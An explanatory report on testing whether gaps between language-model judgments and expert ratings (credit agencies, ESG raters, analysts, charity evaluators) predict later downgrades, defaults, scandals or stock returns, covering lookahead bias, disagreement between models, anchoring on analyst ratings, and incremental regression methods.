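# Testing whether disagreements between language models and expert raters predict later scandals, rating changes or stock returns

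## The claim that a model saw what raters missed

Credit agencies judge whether a borrower will repay, stock analysts tell investors what to buy, ESG raters score a company's environmental, social and governance record or risks, and charity evaluators advise donors. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can judge the same organizations, and its judgment sometimes differs widely from the published one. In this report, an expert rating is the published judgment of a specialist body, and the gap is the difference between that rating and the model's judgment once both are on the same scale. The claim that a large gap reflects something the raters missed implies that a scandal, a downgrade or a fall in the share price should follow. Data can show whether it does, but few studies have tested this directly.

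The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how the claim arises. US regulators seized the bank, a California lender to technology companies, on 10 March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Later that month, Matt Eskridge described in a blog post, *GPT4 and Silicon Valley Bank*, giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, figures from the bank's 2021 balance sheet without the bank's name. Mortgage-backed securities made up 47.6% of the assets and risky loans to technology companies another 31.1%, while 92.5% of the liabilities were deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. Eskridge listed six dangers and asked GPT-4 to score each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. When the two scores were multiplied, interest rate risk ranked highest at 16, ahead of a recession and changes in house prices at 12 each.

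Eskridge called the response "spot-on", and that description has some merit, since rising rates had reduced the value of the bank's bonds. The experts seemed to have missed the problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, recounts that the credit agency Moody's kept the bank at A3, the seventh-highest of 21 ratings, until two days before the seizure, and then cut it by one step.

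Several facts weaken this case. GPT-4 ranked a bank run, which caused the failure, last on the list of dangers, with 5 points and the lowest possible likelihood. It never graded the bank as a whole, so there is no grade to compare with the A3. Eskridge also chose the bank and wrote the list of dangers after the failure. Many banks that survived also held long-dated bonds in 2021, and the post doesn't show how GPT-4 would have scored them. Spotting the problem didn't require a language model either. According to the Cato Institute, the investor William Martin's firm pointed out on Twitter in January 2023 that the bank's bond losses exceeded its tangible common equity, roughly the owners' cushion against losses. Martin was betting against the shares, but he worked from public filings.

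### From a story to a forecast

Testing the claim requires an outcome named in advance, a deadline, a comparison group, and a record of the model's false alarms. Published success stories tend to lack at least one of these.

CFA Institute's *AI’s Role in Addressing Risk in Supply Chains at Scale* (2026) describes a system that scores company filings for vague and convoluted language. Using filings up to early 2023, it flagged Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for Boeing, eleven months before a door plug blew out of a Boeing airliner in January 2024. Vague prose in an annual report could plausibly precede bad earnings, but it is much less clear why it would precede a door plug blowout. The same flag would also have looked like a successful prediction if Spirit had instead missed a debt payment or lost a big contract. The article gives no count of the other suppliers the system flagged.

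If a warning has no deadline, it can be counted as correct however late the failure comes. In *How Moody's Surety Risk Intelligence framework signaled financial strain*, Tibbets reviews the default probabilities that a Moody's model assigned to Blue Ridge Power, a subsidiary of the American solar developer Pine Gate Renewables. The probability crossed its warning threshold in April 2022 and the bankruptcy came in November 2025, which Tibbets counts as more than three years of lead time. A lender who looks one year ahead would have counted a false alarm in each of the first three years.

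Lead times can also be shorter than claimed. In *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that their model warned about the Chinese property developer Vanke "far ahead" of the rating agencies. The model is a conventional statistical learner that uses 167 indicators, not a language model. At the end of September 2023, it predicted that the extra interest investors demanded on two Vanke bonds would jump in October. Fitch downgraded Vanke less than three weeks later, on 17 October, and Moody's did so on 24 November. But S&P kept its rating unchanged all year, and nine Chinese agencies stayed at AAA, the top grade.

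S&P Global (2026), the parent of Moody's main rival, reports a better-stated test, though it sells the model being tested. The model, CTS, estimates the chance that a company's credit will deteriorate within a year. S&P took companies that already carried the same kind of warning from its analysts, a negative outlook or a place on its watch list, and sorted them into fifths by the model's estimate. Over the next twelve months the agency downgraded 54% of the riskiest fifth and 17% of the safest, so nearly half of the model's strongest warnings were not followed by a downgrade in that time. The test comes close to measuring incremental prediction, meaning what a model's judgment adds to a forecast that already uses the expert rating and other easily obtained information. It falls short because the fifths may have differed in their letter grades, which alone could account for some of the spread.

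Even an excellent model produces mostly false alarms when it predicts a rare event. S&P Global (2025), which has tracked defaults since 1981, found that an average of 0.14% of companies in its BBB category default in a given year. That is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome among all organizations of that kind. Among 1,000 such companies, one or two will default in a year. If a model flags 100 of them and catches every defaulter, it has done very well, but 98 or 99 of its flags are still false alarms. Someone who reports only the correct flags can make the model look much more accurate than it is.

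### What the expert ratings claim to measure

We can interpret a gap between a model and a rater only if we know what the rater was trying to do, and the four kinds of rater have quite different aims.

Credit ratings are the closest to forecasts. S&P describes its ratings as a rank ordering of default risk and checks them against actual defaults. From safest to riskiest, its "investment grade" ratings are AAA, AA, A and BBB, and its "speculative grade", or junk, ratings are BB, B and CCC. Pluses and minuses mark steps within the letters, and Moody's uses a parallel scale with slightly different symbols. S&P Global reports that average one-year default rates follow this ordering, rising from 0.05% in the A category to 0.56% in BB, 2.93% in B and 26.12% in CCC and below.

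These ratings change slowly. Of the 6,815 companies and other issuers that S&P rated at the start of 2024, 76.6% had the same rating at the end of the year; the agency had upgraded 9.6% and downgraded 5.8%. Downgrades cluster in bad years and peaked at 19.1% in 2009. Moody's had rated Silicon Valley Bank A3 for more than a decade. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and Wu and colleagues cite researchers who blame this "issuer-pays" arrangement for inflated and late ratings.

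Rating agencies do sometimes miss real risks. Egan-Jones (2026), a smaller agency that benefits when its rivals look bad, cites the subprime car lender Tricolor, whose bonds had ratings at or near AA before a cut to CCC. But a single failure does not show that a rating was wrong, because an investment-grade rating still allows for a small chance of default. The agencies deserve some credit for how rare these defaults are. S&P counted seven investment-grade defaults from 2010 through 2024, and *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) reports that S&P's study for 2025 found none.

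ESG ratings are harder to define. *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* (2025) defines ESG scoring as a way to evaluate a company's performance and risks on environmental, social and governance matters, but a coal company with careful managers could do badly on one and tolerably on the other. MSCI, one of the largest raters, aims to measure financial risk to the company rather than how well the company behaves. Raters typically review a company about once a year, and sometimes sooner after a serious controversy. Investors pay for most of the ratings through subscriptions, though some raters also sell services to the companies they score.

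Few ESG raters promise to predict scandals, but their scores carry some information about them. *Stock price reactions to ESG news* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2023) found that the average of several raters' scores predicted whether later ESG news about a company would be good or bad, though less well when the raters disagreed. The paper adds that predicting news is only one dimension of a rating's quality. So a model that scores a company far below its ESG rating may be measuring something different from the rating. Models also weigh topics differently from people. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), they rated environmental and social topics as more financially material than human investors did (2.84 versus 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4).

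An analyst recommendation ("buy", "hold" or "sell") is a view about a share price, usually over the next year or so, and it can change whenever the company reports earnings or the price moves. The analyst typically works for a brokerage or investment bank, which earns money from clients who trade and sometimes from the companies its analysts cover. An analyst can reasonably rate a sound, honest company "sell" because its shares are overpriced, so a model that rates the company highly may not disagree with the analyst.

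Charity Navigator awards up to four stars, based largely on American charities' tax filings, so its ratings tend to change when new filings arrive, often many months after the period they cover. GiveWell instead estimates how much good a donation does in a small number of programs and revises its estimates as evidence comes in. Donors and foundations fund both evaluators, and charities do not pay for their ratings. Neither evaluator forecasts scandals. A charity with orderly accounts and a functioning board can earn four stars even if its director is abusive, as long as nobody has complained yet.

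### How a model comes to hold a view

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. When asked to grade a company, it draws on whatever that writing contained about the company, including news, lawsuits, filings, forum gossip and, very likely, the expert ratings themselves. The training cutoff is the date after which events are absent from that writing. GPT-4 gave Eskridge a cutoff of September 2021 and answered "false" when asked whether regulators had ever seized Silicon Valley Bank, which was correct as of that date.

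The user can also supply a document and ask the model to judge its contents. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, and scored the likelihood of a downgrade. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance that S&P would downgrade the company within twelve months of the call. This is a proper forecast, with an outcome and a deadline, from a small 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026. But the paper tests the accuracy of the model's score, not whether the gap between that score and the rating predicts anything.

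Language models can disagree even when they are given the document, so there is no single "model's view". In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026), four language models scored Japanese companies from their ESG documents. The models ranked the companies similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.71, but on one of the three criteria their agreement on the actual scores was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

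Some models search the web or a database before they answer, and sometimes they retrieve the rater's own opinion. CreditCompanion, an assistant from S&P Global (2026), looks up the agency's research when it answers, and Moody's (2026) announced in April that its risk data and credit tools would be available inside Anthropic's Claude. A model that has just read an agency's report is a poor source of second opinions on that agency's ratings. Close agreement is then weak evidence for the rating, and a small gap might have been larger if the model had not read the report.

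These routes determine what a test can establish. A backtest runs a forecasting method on past events whose outcomes are already known, while a forward test records forecasts before the outcomes occur. Lookahead bias is the inflation of a backtest's results by information that did not exist on the date of the supposed forecast. For example, a model with a 2026 cutoff that is asked to judge Silicon Valley Bank "as of 2021" has already been trained on accounts of the bank's failure, and with live search it can look them up. CFA Institute explains that the Spirit AeroSystems test left out general-purpose language models for this reason, since their training text covers what later happened to Boeing and Spirit. Eskridge's backtest was more careful than it looks, because the first prompt did not name the bank and the model's stated cutoff came before the failure. Hindsight still influenced the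 test because the human knew which bank to pick and which dangers to list.

### Four families of outcome

The claim that raters missed something could prove true in four ways: the rater revises its rating, the organization fails, a scandal breaks, or the share price falls. A model can predict one of these well without being any use for predicting the others.

A rating change is a decision by the rater, so a model could predict it by learning the habits of the committee at S&P or Moody's, without knowing anything about the company that the committee doesn't. In S&P's long-run averages, about 11% of issuers are downgraded each year and 1.5% default, so most downgraded companies keep paying their debts. A model may also find the signal in what other investors hold. Chicago Booth's *AI Identifies Early Signs of Ratings Downgrades* describes how four economists used machine learning (again, not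 a language model) on the bond holdings of mutual funds and insurers to flag investment-grade companies that were likely to fall to junk within a year.

Raters have usually identified the companies at risk of failure already. Of the companies that defaulted in 2024 with a rating at the start of the year, S&P had all but one in speculative grade. A model could therefore predict default very well by agreeing with the agency, and its disagreements might add nothing. The result also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Nearly 60% of the 2024 defaults were distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept worse terms than they were originally promised and the company often stays in business. Losses also vary between defaults. Sheridan notes that when the Australian lender AxsessToday defaulted in 2018, holders of its secured bonds got all their capital back, while holders of its unsecured bonds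 got about 34%.

A scandal requires both misconduct and someone to expose it. If no journalist, regulator or employee uncovers a fraud, the company appears clean in the data, and a model's correct warning is counted as a false alarm. Famous companies attract more scrutiny, so a model might score well on this test by predicting press attention. Many companies also come through an ethical scandal without missing a debt payment, so a model that is good at detecting misconduct won't necessarily be good at predicting default.

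Stock returns are the hardest outcome to predict, because a forecast has to add to what the price already reflects. On 6 March 2023, four days before regulators seized Silicon Valley Bank, an S&P Global model based on share prices put the bank's risk of default at nearly five times the median for US regional banks. Investors had already marked the bank down, while Moody's still rated it A3. A language model that rated the bank poorly that morning would have disagreed with Moody's but agreed with the market. Serafeim and Yoon found that the average ESG rating predicted later news in general, but that a rating predicted stock returns among companies on which the raters disagreed sharply, and that this rating came from the single rater with the best record of predicting news.

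## Why a model's judgment departs from an expert rating

Suppose an ESG rater gives a company 7 out of 10 and a language model gives it 4. The model may have information that the rater hasn't used yet. It may also be applying a different criterion, or its score may reflect the company's fame and the tone of its press coverage. Its information may be too old in live use or too recent in a backtest. Some of the gap may also be chance, and another model or another wording of the question might have produced a 6.

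A gap between the model's judgment and the expert rating supports the claim that the raters missed something only if the gap comes from new information. One gap isn't enough to identify its source, but each source should lead to a different pattern later, which a test can look for.

### Information the rater has not used

If the model has detected a real problem, the rater should eventually learn of it and move the rating toward the model's judgment. Trouble should also be more common among companies the model marked down than among other companies with the same rating. A regression that includes both the rating and the model's judgment can test this. GPT-4o-mini's scores of earnings calls were associated with later S&P downgrades, which fits this pattern, though that study didn't measure the gap between the scores and the ratings.

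When an expert rating moves toward a model's, that is weaker evidence that the model was right than it seems, because experts use models too. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* examined more than 36,000 reports that analysts at top brokerages wrote in 2023 and 2024, and used detection software to identify text that a language model had probably written. After analysts began using the models, they issued more buy recommendations and upgrades for companies with high ESG scores and became slightly less optimistic about companies with low ones. So if a model rates a high-ESG company above the analysts' consensus and upgrades follow, the model may have detected something the analysts had missed, or the analysts may have started consulting a similar model. Analysts chose when to adopt the tools, so other changes in their work could explain part of the shift. Even so, the possibility that models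 influence ratings is a good reason to prefer outcomes that the rater doesn't decide, such as a missed debt payment.

### A different criterion

When the model and the rater use the same facts but weigh them differently, the rater has no reason to change its rating, so the gap should persist from year to year and run in the same direction across whole industries. A model that puts more weight on carbon emissions than the rater does will score cement makers lower every year. These gaps might still predict, for example, losses when a carbon tax takes effect, but a list of cement makers would predict the same losses.

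Language models seem to have their own criteria for ESG. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* put questions from two published investor surveys to ten models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered one survey as a fund manager picking shares between November 2023 and February 2024, and the other as an ordinary American investor. The researchers averaged 100 answers to each question from each model, using settings that keep randomness low.

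The fund managers ranked environmental and social performance last among six sources of a company's long-term value, and the models ranked it fifth on average. The differences were larger on particular topics, above all greenhouse gas emissions, whose financial importance the models rated at 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.50 for the managers. On a scale from -2 to +2, the models rated the expected stock market performance of companies with good environmental and social records at +1.19 on average, compared with +0.57 for the managers. For companies with poor records, the averages were -1.22 and -0.70. A third of the managers would not give up any return for better environmental and social performance, an answer that none of the ten models gave.

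When the researchers removed the assigned role from their questions to the ChatGPT models, the answers became even more favorable to ESG, so the role did not create this tilt.

The study compared models with investors, not ESG raters, and the models gave general opinions rather than scores for named companies, so it doesn't measure a gap with an expert rating. Part of the uniformity the study emphasizes in the models, compared with the humans, comes from its design, because a hundred low-randomness answers from one model in one role are bound to resemble each other more than the answers of a hundred different people. The similarity between models from different developers is harder to explain by the design. It means that five models can all disagree with a rater in the same direction without having five independent reasons or any new information.

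### Copying the rating

A model that has read the expert's rating tends to move toward it. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) measured the size of this shift using 8,868 analyst reports on companies in nine sectors. The first sentence of each report stated the analyst's rating as bullish, neutral or bearish. Models ranging from small open ones to GPT-5 read the report intact, without that sentence, or with a false rating in its place, then gave their own rating.

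GPT-5's rating differed from the analyst's for 12.6% of the reports with the sentence removed and 5.4% with it in place. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 20.5% and 9.4%. Including one sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) therefore removed more than half of each model's disagreements. The models matched most ratings even without the sentence because 72% of the ratings were bullish, which a model could match by always answering "bullish", and because the rest of the report still contained the analyst's arguments.

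Agreeing with an analyst isn't necessarily a mistake, since the rating is evidence too. But Hu and Zhao report that models tended to follow false ratings placed above analysis that contradicted them, and that large models such as GPT-5 were susceptible too.

It is less clear whether the disagreements lost by showing models the analyst's rating were useful. Hu and Zhao graded every rating against the stock's later return, counting 30% of cases as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. When the models saw the analyst's rating, they were right about 33% of the time, nearly the same as the analysts. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. Without the rating, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse. A test of the gap between model and analyst should clearly keep the rating out of the model's input, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that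 the extra disagreements will predict returns. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Fame, news tone and the wrong date

A model's training data probably includes thousands of articles about Tesla and almost none about a mid-sized maker of industrial valves. If fame or press tone causes the gap between the model's judgment and the expert rating, the gap should grow with the amount of coverage or vary with its tone, and it should shrink when a researcher hides the company's name. Such a gap could still predict scandals, since press attention helps to expose them.

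There is little direct evidence on whether a company's fame affects a model's judgment. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin, which found that a model's prior information about a company materially affected its sentiment scores, which rate how positive or negative a text is. A test of Google's Gemini is relevant to news tone, but it belongs with the evidence on stock returns.

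If a gap exists because the model's information is outdated, it closes when the model is updated rather than when the expert rating changes. For example, if S&P downgrades a company in March 2026 and the model's training data end in 2025, the model will tend to rate the company higher than S&P does until its developer releases a newer version. Anyone who treated that gap as a forecast would wrongly expect an upgrade. With lookahead bias, the gaps predict failures very well up to the training cutoff and much less well after it.

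Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether market reactions seen in training bias a model's scores. They asked seven models from seven developers to score earnings calls from 2024 using only the transcripts. The DeepSeek model's training data ended in July 2024. If it had absorbed the market's reaction to the earlier calls, its sentiment scores should have correlated more strongly with share-price movements before that date than after it. Instead, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.27, and it rose by the same amount for the five models whose cutoffs fell outside 2024. This is reassuring about scores based on a supplied text, but it has little bearing on a model given only a company's name, which has to rely on its training.

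### Chance variation between models and prompts

If a model differs from an expert rating by chance, the gap should predict nothing and should disappear when someone asks the model again or tries another one. Chance plays an especially large part in the largest gaps, which are the ones people tend to write about, because selecting the most extreme disagreements also selects the most extreme errors.

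In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) asked six AI services how a headline about the cinema chain AMC would affect its share price the next day. The headline said that AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing deal. OpenAI's service answered "bad", with a sentiment score of 40 out of 100, while Microsoft's Azure service answered "good", with a score of 70. Both services run the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Cheng and colleagues attribute differences between the two services to their system prompts and processing, so this disagreement probably isn't due to anything about AMC.

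Boustanifar and Mansouri measured how much language models' judgments differ from one another. Seven models scored the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls by large American companies in the S&P 500. They used identical prompts, with the randomness setting at zero, and scored each call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, management clarity, political risk and integrity. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52, where 1 means that both put the calls in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity.

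To see where the differences came from, they split each score into parts:

score = overall average + call effect + model effect + remainder

The call effect is the models' shared view of a particular call. The model effect is a model's general strictness or generosity, and the remainder is its particular reaction to one call. On average, the three accounted for 34.4%, 33.4% and 32.2% of the variation. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores is one easy way to correct for general strictness. The remainder is harder to deal with, because it can't be distinguished from an insight about the company in a single model's score.

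For integrity, the call effect made up 12.8% of the variation and the remainder 28.4%. After adjusting for strictness, 31% of a single model's ranking reflects a view common to the models, calculated as 12.8 / (12.8 + 28.4). Averaging seven models divides the remainder by seven and raises that share to 76%. For sentiment, the same calculation gives 82% for one model and 97% for seven. A single model's gap on integrity is therefore mostly that model's own reaction. A study of agreement can't rule out that the reaction is an insight the other six lacked, but it would be strange to assume so.

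Some of this variation comes from different criteria. In its November 2024 call, the retailer Best Buy discussed the effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the company's political risk at 0.75 out of 1 because of the tariffs, while a Qwen model from Alibaba also mentioned them but gave a score of 0. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the two models defined political risk differently, although Qwen's answer looks more like a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt listed tariffs as an example of political risk.

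More exact instructions did not reliably help. When the models rated in general terms how specific the managers' answers were, the average correlation was 0.54. When they had to count names, dates, amounts and similar items and divide by the number of words, it fell to 0.23, largely because they miscounted the words. The models also could not identify their own doubtful scores. On calls where both models in a pair reported relatively high confidence, they agreed slightly less than usual.

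Several of the seven models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and old by the standards of late 2026. Boustanifar and Mansouri therefore repeated three of the measures on 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. Agreement was higher than with the same developers' earlier models on two measures, rising from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the counting task. It stayed just above 0.9 for sentiment. Newer models reduce the disagreement, but much of it remains on two of the three measures.

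The choice of model can also determine a study's findings. When Boustanifar and Mansouri compared climate-risk scores from seven models with share-price reactions to the calls, Qwen's scores were associated with significantly worse reactions, while the other six models' scores showed no clear relation.

### What disagreement between models predicts

Variation between models could still be useful if models disagree mainly about companies that are hard to judge. Analysts and investors should then disagree about the same companies. Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged the spread of the models' scores for each call over all thirteen measures. A wider spread was not associated with more disagreement among analysts about the next quarter's earnings, or with larger errors in their forecasts. It was also unrelated to trading volume, return variance and the bid-ask spread around the call.

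Cheng and colleagues found otherwise. They gave their six services 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 about 3,895 American stocks, and measured how widely the services' sentiment ratings for the next day differed. When that spread was one standard deviation wider, the stock returned 0.12% less over the rest of the week, after the first day, and 0.33% less over the rest of the month. With all the controls included, the weekly result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the monthly one passes it comfortably. Trading volume was higher too, by roughly 4.6% on the next day according to their coefficients. (They report 2.24%, but that is a percentage of a standard deviation.)

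Cheng and colleagues base their explanation on a 1977 argument by the economist Edward Miller. When a share is hard to bet against, optimists set its price, so shares that investors disagree about start out too expensive and do worse later. If investors get their opinions from chatbots, they will disagree when the chatbots do. As support, Cheng and colleagues estimate that the weekly effect was two thirds smaller during ChatGPT outages, although that estimate is also not statistically significant at the 5% level.

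The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Boustanifar and Mansouri did not test whether later returns were high or low, so the findings conflict only on trading volume. They also studied only large companies. In the headline data, the effect on weekly returns fades as companies get bigger. Based on the coefficients, it reaches zero at a market value of around $3.6 billion, assuming Cheng and colleagues measured market value in millions of dollars. Nearly every company in the S&P 500 is worth more than that.

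The studies also differ in their inputs, measures and sample sizes. A model given only a headline has to guess most of the story, whereas the managers' answers averaged about 3,900 words per call. The spread in the headline study concerns a stock's prospects, which investors also disagree about. The thirteen-measure average combines sentiment with teamwork, respect and a ratio based on miscounted words, so it could easily hide a useful signal from one measure. The headline study could detect much smaller effects because it had about 86,000 observations for volume, compared with 1,890 in the call study.

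Knowledge of later events does not explain the conflict well. The models behind the six services had training cutoffs between March and November 2023, so their training data may include some of that year's news, but the results for returns and volume were similar in 2024 alone. Boustanifar and Mansouri found little sign of leakage in their own data.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement they measured isn't noise, because services that reached different verdicts also gave different reasons. That is weak evidence, since a model that has answered "bad" will then write a reason for "bad". The AMC example suggests that at least some of the disagreement is noise. Still, noise usually weakens a measured relation rather than creating one, so the return result deserves some weight. Disagreement between models about the news probably carries a little information about smaller stocks. But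 neither study compares a model with an expert rating, and a wide spread between models doesn't show whether the rating is too high or too low.

Agreement among several models can also make a judgment seem more trustworthy. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested whether such agreement goes with smaller errors, using 928 forecasts of returns over about three months. The investment platform iPulse AI issued the forecasts between April and July 2026, and they covered 232 assets, mostly shares. Each forecast was the average of seven "advisors", all versions of Gemini with different instructions. The average error was 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts where the advisors agreed most, and 21.05 in the quarter where they agreed least.

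The advisors agreed about assets with calm prices, which are easier for anyone to forecast, so their agreement is a less useful signal of confidence than it appears. A forecast of no change also did better where they agreed, with an error of 9.89 points compared with 21.15 points in the other group.

A simple volatility rule, which needs no language model, picked out accurate forecasts better than agreement did. Ramdowar selected the quarter of assets whose prices had fluctuated least over the previous 60 trading days, and the forecasts for those assets had an average error of 7.97 points. The rule's advantage over agreement almost disappears when one of the four batches of forecasts is excluded.

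Ramdowar has a commercial interest in the subject through an affiliation with iPulse AI. That interest seems unlikely to have produced this result, since the platform's advisors did no better overall than a forecast of no change. The study left out the method the platform uses to combine its advisors. It also tested only one developer's models. Agreement between different developers' models might be stronger evidence, although their shared tilt on ESG is a reason to doubt that. Agreement between models shouldn't count as support for a gap without at least a check that it adds predictive information beyond the organization's past volatility.

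## Turning a disagreement into a forecast and scoring it

Suppose S&P rates a company BBB and a language model rates it BB. To test whether the disagreement means anything, a researcher has to turn it into a claim that events could prove wrong, for example, that S&P is more likely to downgrade this company in the next twelve months than other companies it rates BBB. The comparison has to be with other BBB companies because otherwise a model could appear to predict downgrades just by picking companies in a grade where downgrades are common.

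### Scale, date, outcome and horizon

Subtracting one judgment from another requires a common scale, and letter grades are a poor one because the steps between them represent very different changes in risk. In S&P's long-run averages, moving from A to BBB adds 0.09 percentage points to a company's yearly risk of default, while moving from B to CCC or below adds 23 points. A researcher can replace each grade with its average default rate p and then take the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out small probabilities. On this scale, the same two moves are 1.0 and 2.5. ESG scores and charity stars have no corresponding default rates, so ranks within an industry and year are probably better for them.

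Both judgments also need to use information up to the same date. If S&P last reviewed the company in April and the model is given filings up to December, the model has eight extra months of information and may well forecast better for that reason. The better forecast is useful to a lender, but it doesn't show that the analysts misjudged what they saw in April.

The outcome needs a precise definition, such as a cut of at least one step in S&P's long-term rating between 1 January and 31 December. It also needs a rule for companies that default or stop being rated. Of the issuers that S&P rated at the start of 2024, 8% had done one or the other by the end of the year. Excluding them all as missing data would leave the defaults out of the test.

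### The incremental regression

With those choices made, the test is a regression of the outcome Y on the expert rating E and the model's score M together:

Y = a + bE + cM + controls

Y is 1 if S&P downgrades the company and 0 if it doesn't, and higher values of E and M both mean a safer company. The coefficient c measures how the chance of a downgrade changes with the model's score among companies with the same rating and controls. If the model's score contains information the raters missed, c should be clearly below zero. If c is near zero, the score adds little or nothing to the rating, even if it predicts downgrades well on its own.

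A separate intercept for each combination of grade and year avoids the strong assumption of a single straight line in E. The regression then compares a BBB company in 2025 only with other BBB companies in 2025. The controls should cover whatever a user could easily find out, such as the rating outlook, industry, size, debt and recent share-price volatility. For credit, they should also include a market-implied rating, which analysts work out from the prices of a company's bonds, shares or default insurance. If c falls to about zero when this rating is added, the model's judgment added nothing to what investors already knew.

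Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if adding the other doesn't improve the prediction. Chong and Hendry (1986) proposed the test for large models of the economy in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*. They wanted a test that required nothing from the models' owners except the forecasts. That suits this problem well, since neither rating agencies nor AI companies publish their full workings.

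*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) compares several versions of the test. Chong and Hendry's original version fixes b at 1, so it tests whether the rival forecast explains the first forecaster's errors. Another version requires b and c to add up to 1. The regression above leaves both free, which makes more sense for ratings because a BBB is not a forecast in the units of Y. Clements and Harvey show that c can be zero in the free version even when the restricted versions give the rival forecast some weight.

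In *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, Billakanti and Shin (2025) compared two probability forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, American recessions from 1990 to 2024. They entered both forecasts as log-odds in a probit regression, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. At three months ahead, their own forecast had a coefficient of 0.592. The forecast from a standard machine-learning method had a coefficient of 0.026 (p = 0.69), so it added nothing detectable to theirs.

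A model can be useful without being more accurate than the rater. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018), which compares macroeconomic forecasts, points out that a forecast with larger average errors can still contain useful independent information. A language model that predicts downgrades less well than S&P's ratings do could still improve a forecast that combines the two.

The downgrade study with GPT-4o-mini, *Anonymization and Information Loss*, comes close to running the incremental regression. The model's score remained a strong predictor (t = 5.52) with controls for industry, quarter and nine company measures, including debt, profitability and two standard bankruptcy scores. But the controls do not include the current S&P rating, even though every company in the sample had to have one. The bankruptcy scores probably capture some of the same information as the rating.

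### Why the raw gap misleads

The regression is needed because a model that assigns random scores can pass the simpler test of whether S&P downgrades companies with large gaps more often.

Write the rating as E = Q + u. Q is the company's true quality, and u is the rater's error, which is unrelated to Q and which later revisions remove. A company with a positive u has too high a rating, and its eventual downgrade equals u. Now let M be a random number, unrelated to both Q and u. The covariance between the gap and the later downgrade is

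Cov(E − M, u) = Cov(Q, u) + Var(u) − Cov(M, u) = 0 + Var(u) − 0 = Var(u)

This is above zero whenever the rater makes any errors. Suppose the rating E has a variance of 1, of which errors contribute 0.2, and the random score M also has a variance of 1. The gap then correlates with later downgrades at 0.32, which would look like overwhelming evidence in a sample of 1,000 companies. The correlation comes entirely from E, because overrated companies tend to have high ratings and high ratings tend to exceed a random score. E alone correlates with later downgrades at 0.45, so subtracting M makes the forecast worse.

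The correlation disappears when E is held fixed, because among companies with the same rating the gap varies only with M, which is random. A regression of u on E and M gives b = 0.2 and c = 0. The encompassing test doesn't solve the problem if its weights are forced to add up to 1, because it then amounts to regressing the rater's error on the gap. In this example, it gives the random model a weight of 0.1.

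For comparison, let M be a noisy measure of quality, M = Q + e, where e has a variance of 0.8, four times that of the rater's errors. Now c is −0.17, and E and M together explain 33% of the variation in later downgrades, up from 20% for the rating alone. The regression therefore distinguishes this noisy but useful model from the random one.

The derivation assumes that high ratings are more often too high than low ratings are. If a rater were cautious enough about extreme grades, its errors could be unrelated to its ratings, and a random model's gap would then not predict revisions. Whether or not this assumption holds, when M is random, the gap's covariance with any outcome equals the rating's covariance with that outcome. This works against the model when the outcome is default, because low-rated companies default most and their ratings are the most likely to fall below a random score.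 The companies that the model appears to favor will therefore default more often. A raw gap can thus hide a model's real skill as well as make an unskilled model look skilled.

Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, notes that a difference contains no information beyond its two parts. Using the gap as a predictor forces the coefficients b and c to be equal in size and opposite in sign, a restriction that researchers can test instead of assuming. When Edwards dropped it in data on the jobs people had and the jobs they wanted, the regression explained nearly three times as much of the variation in job satisfaction.

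Gaps are also noisier than the ratings and scores they compare. Suppose a rating has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 10% of its variation is random error, and a model's score has a reliability of 0.7. The average reliability is 0.8. If the two have equal variances and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the gap is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so half of the gap's variation is error.

Entering E and M separately still leaves the problem of measurement error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them, but controlling for people's reports of how hot it felt leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, because the reports measure temperature badly. The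 false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples make this worse. In one scenario with 30,000 observations and fairly reliable measures, the false positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%.

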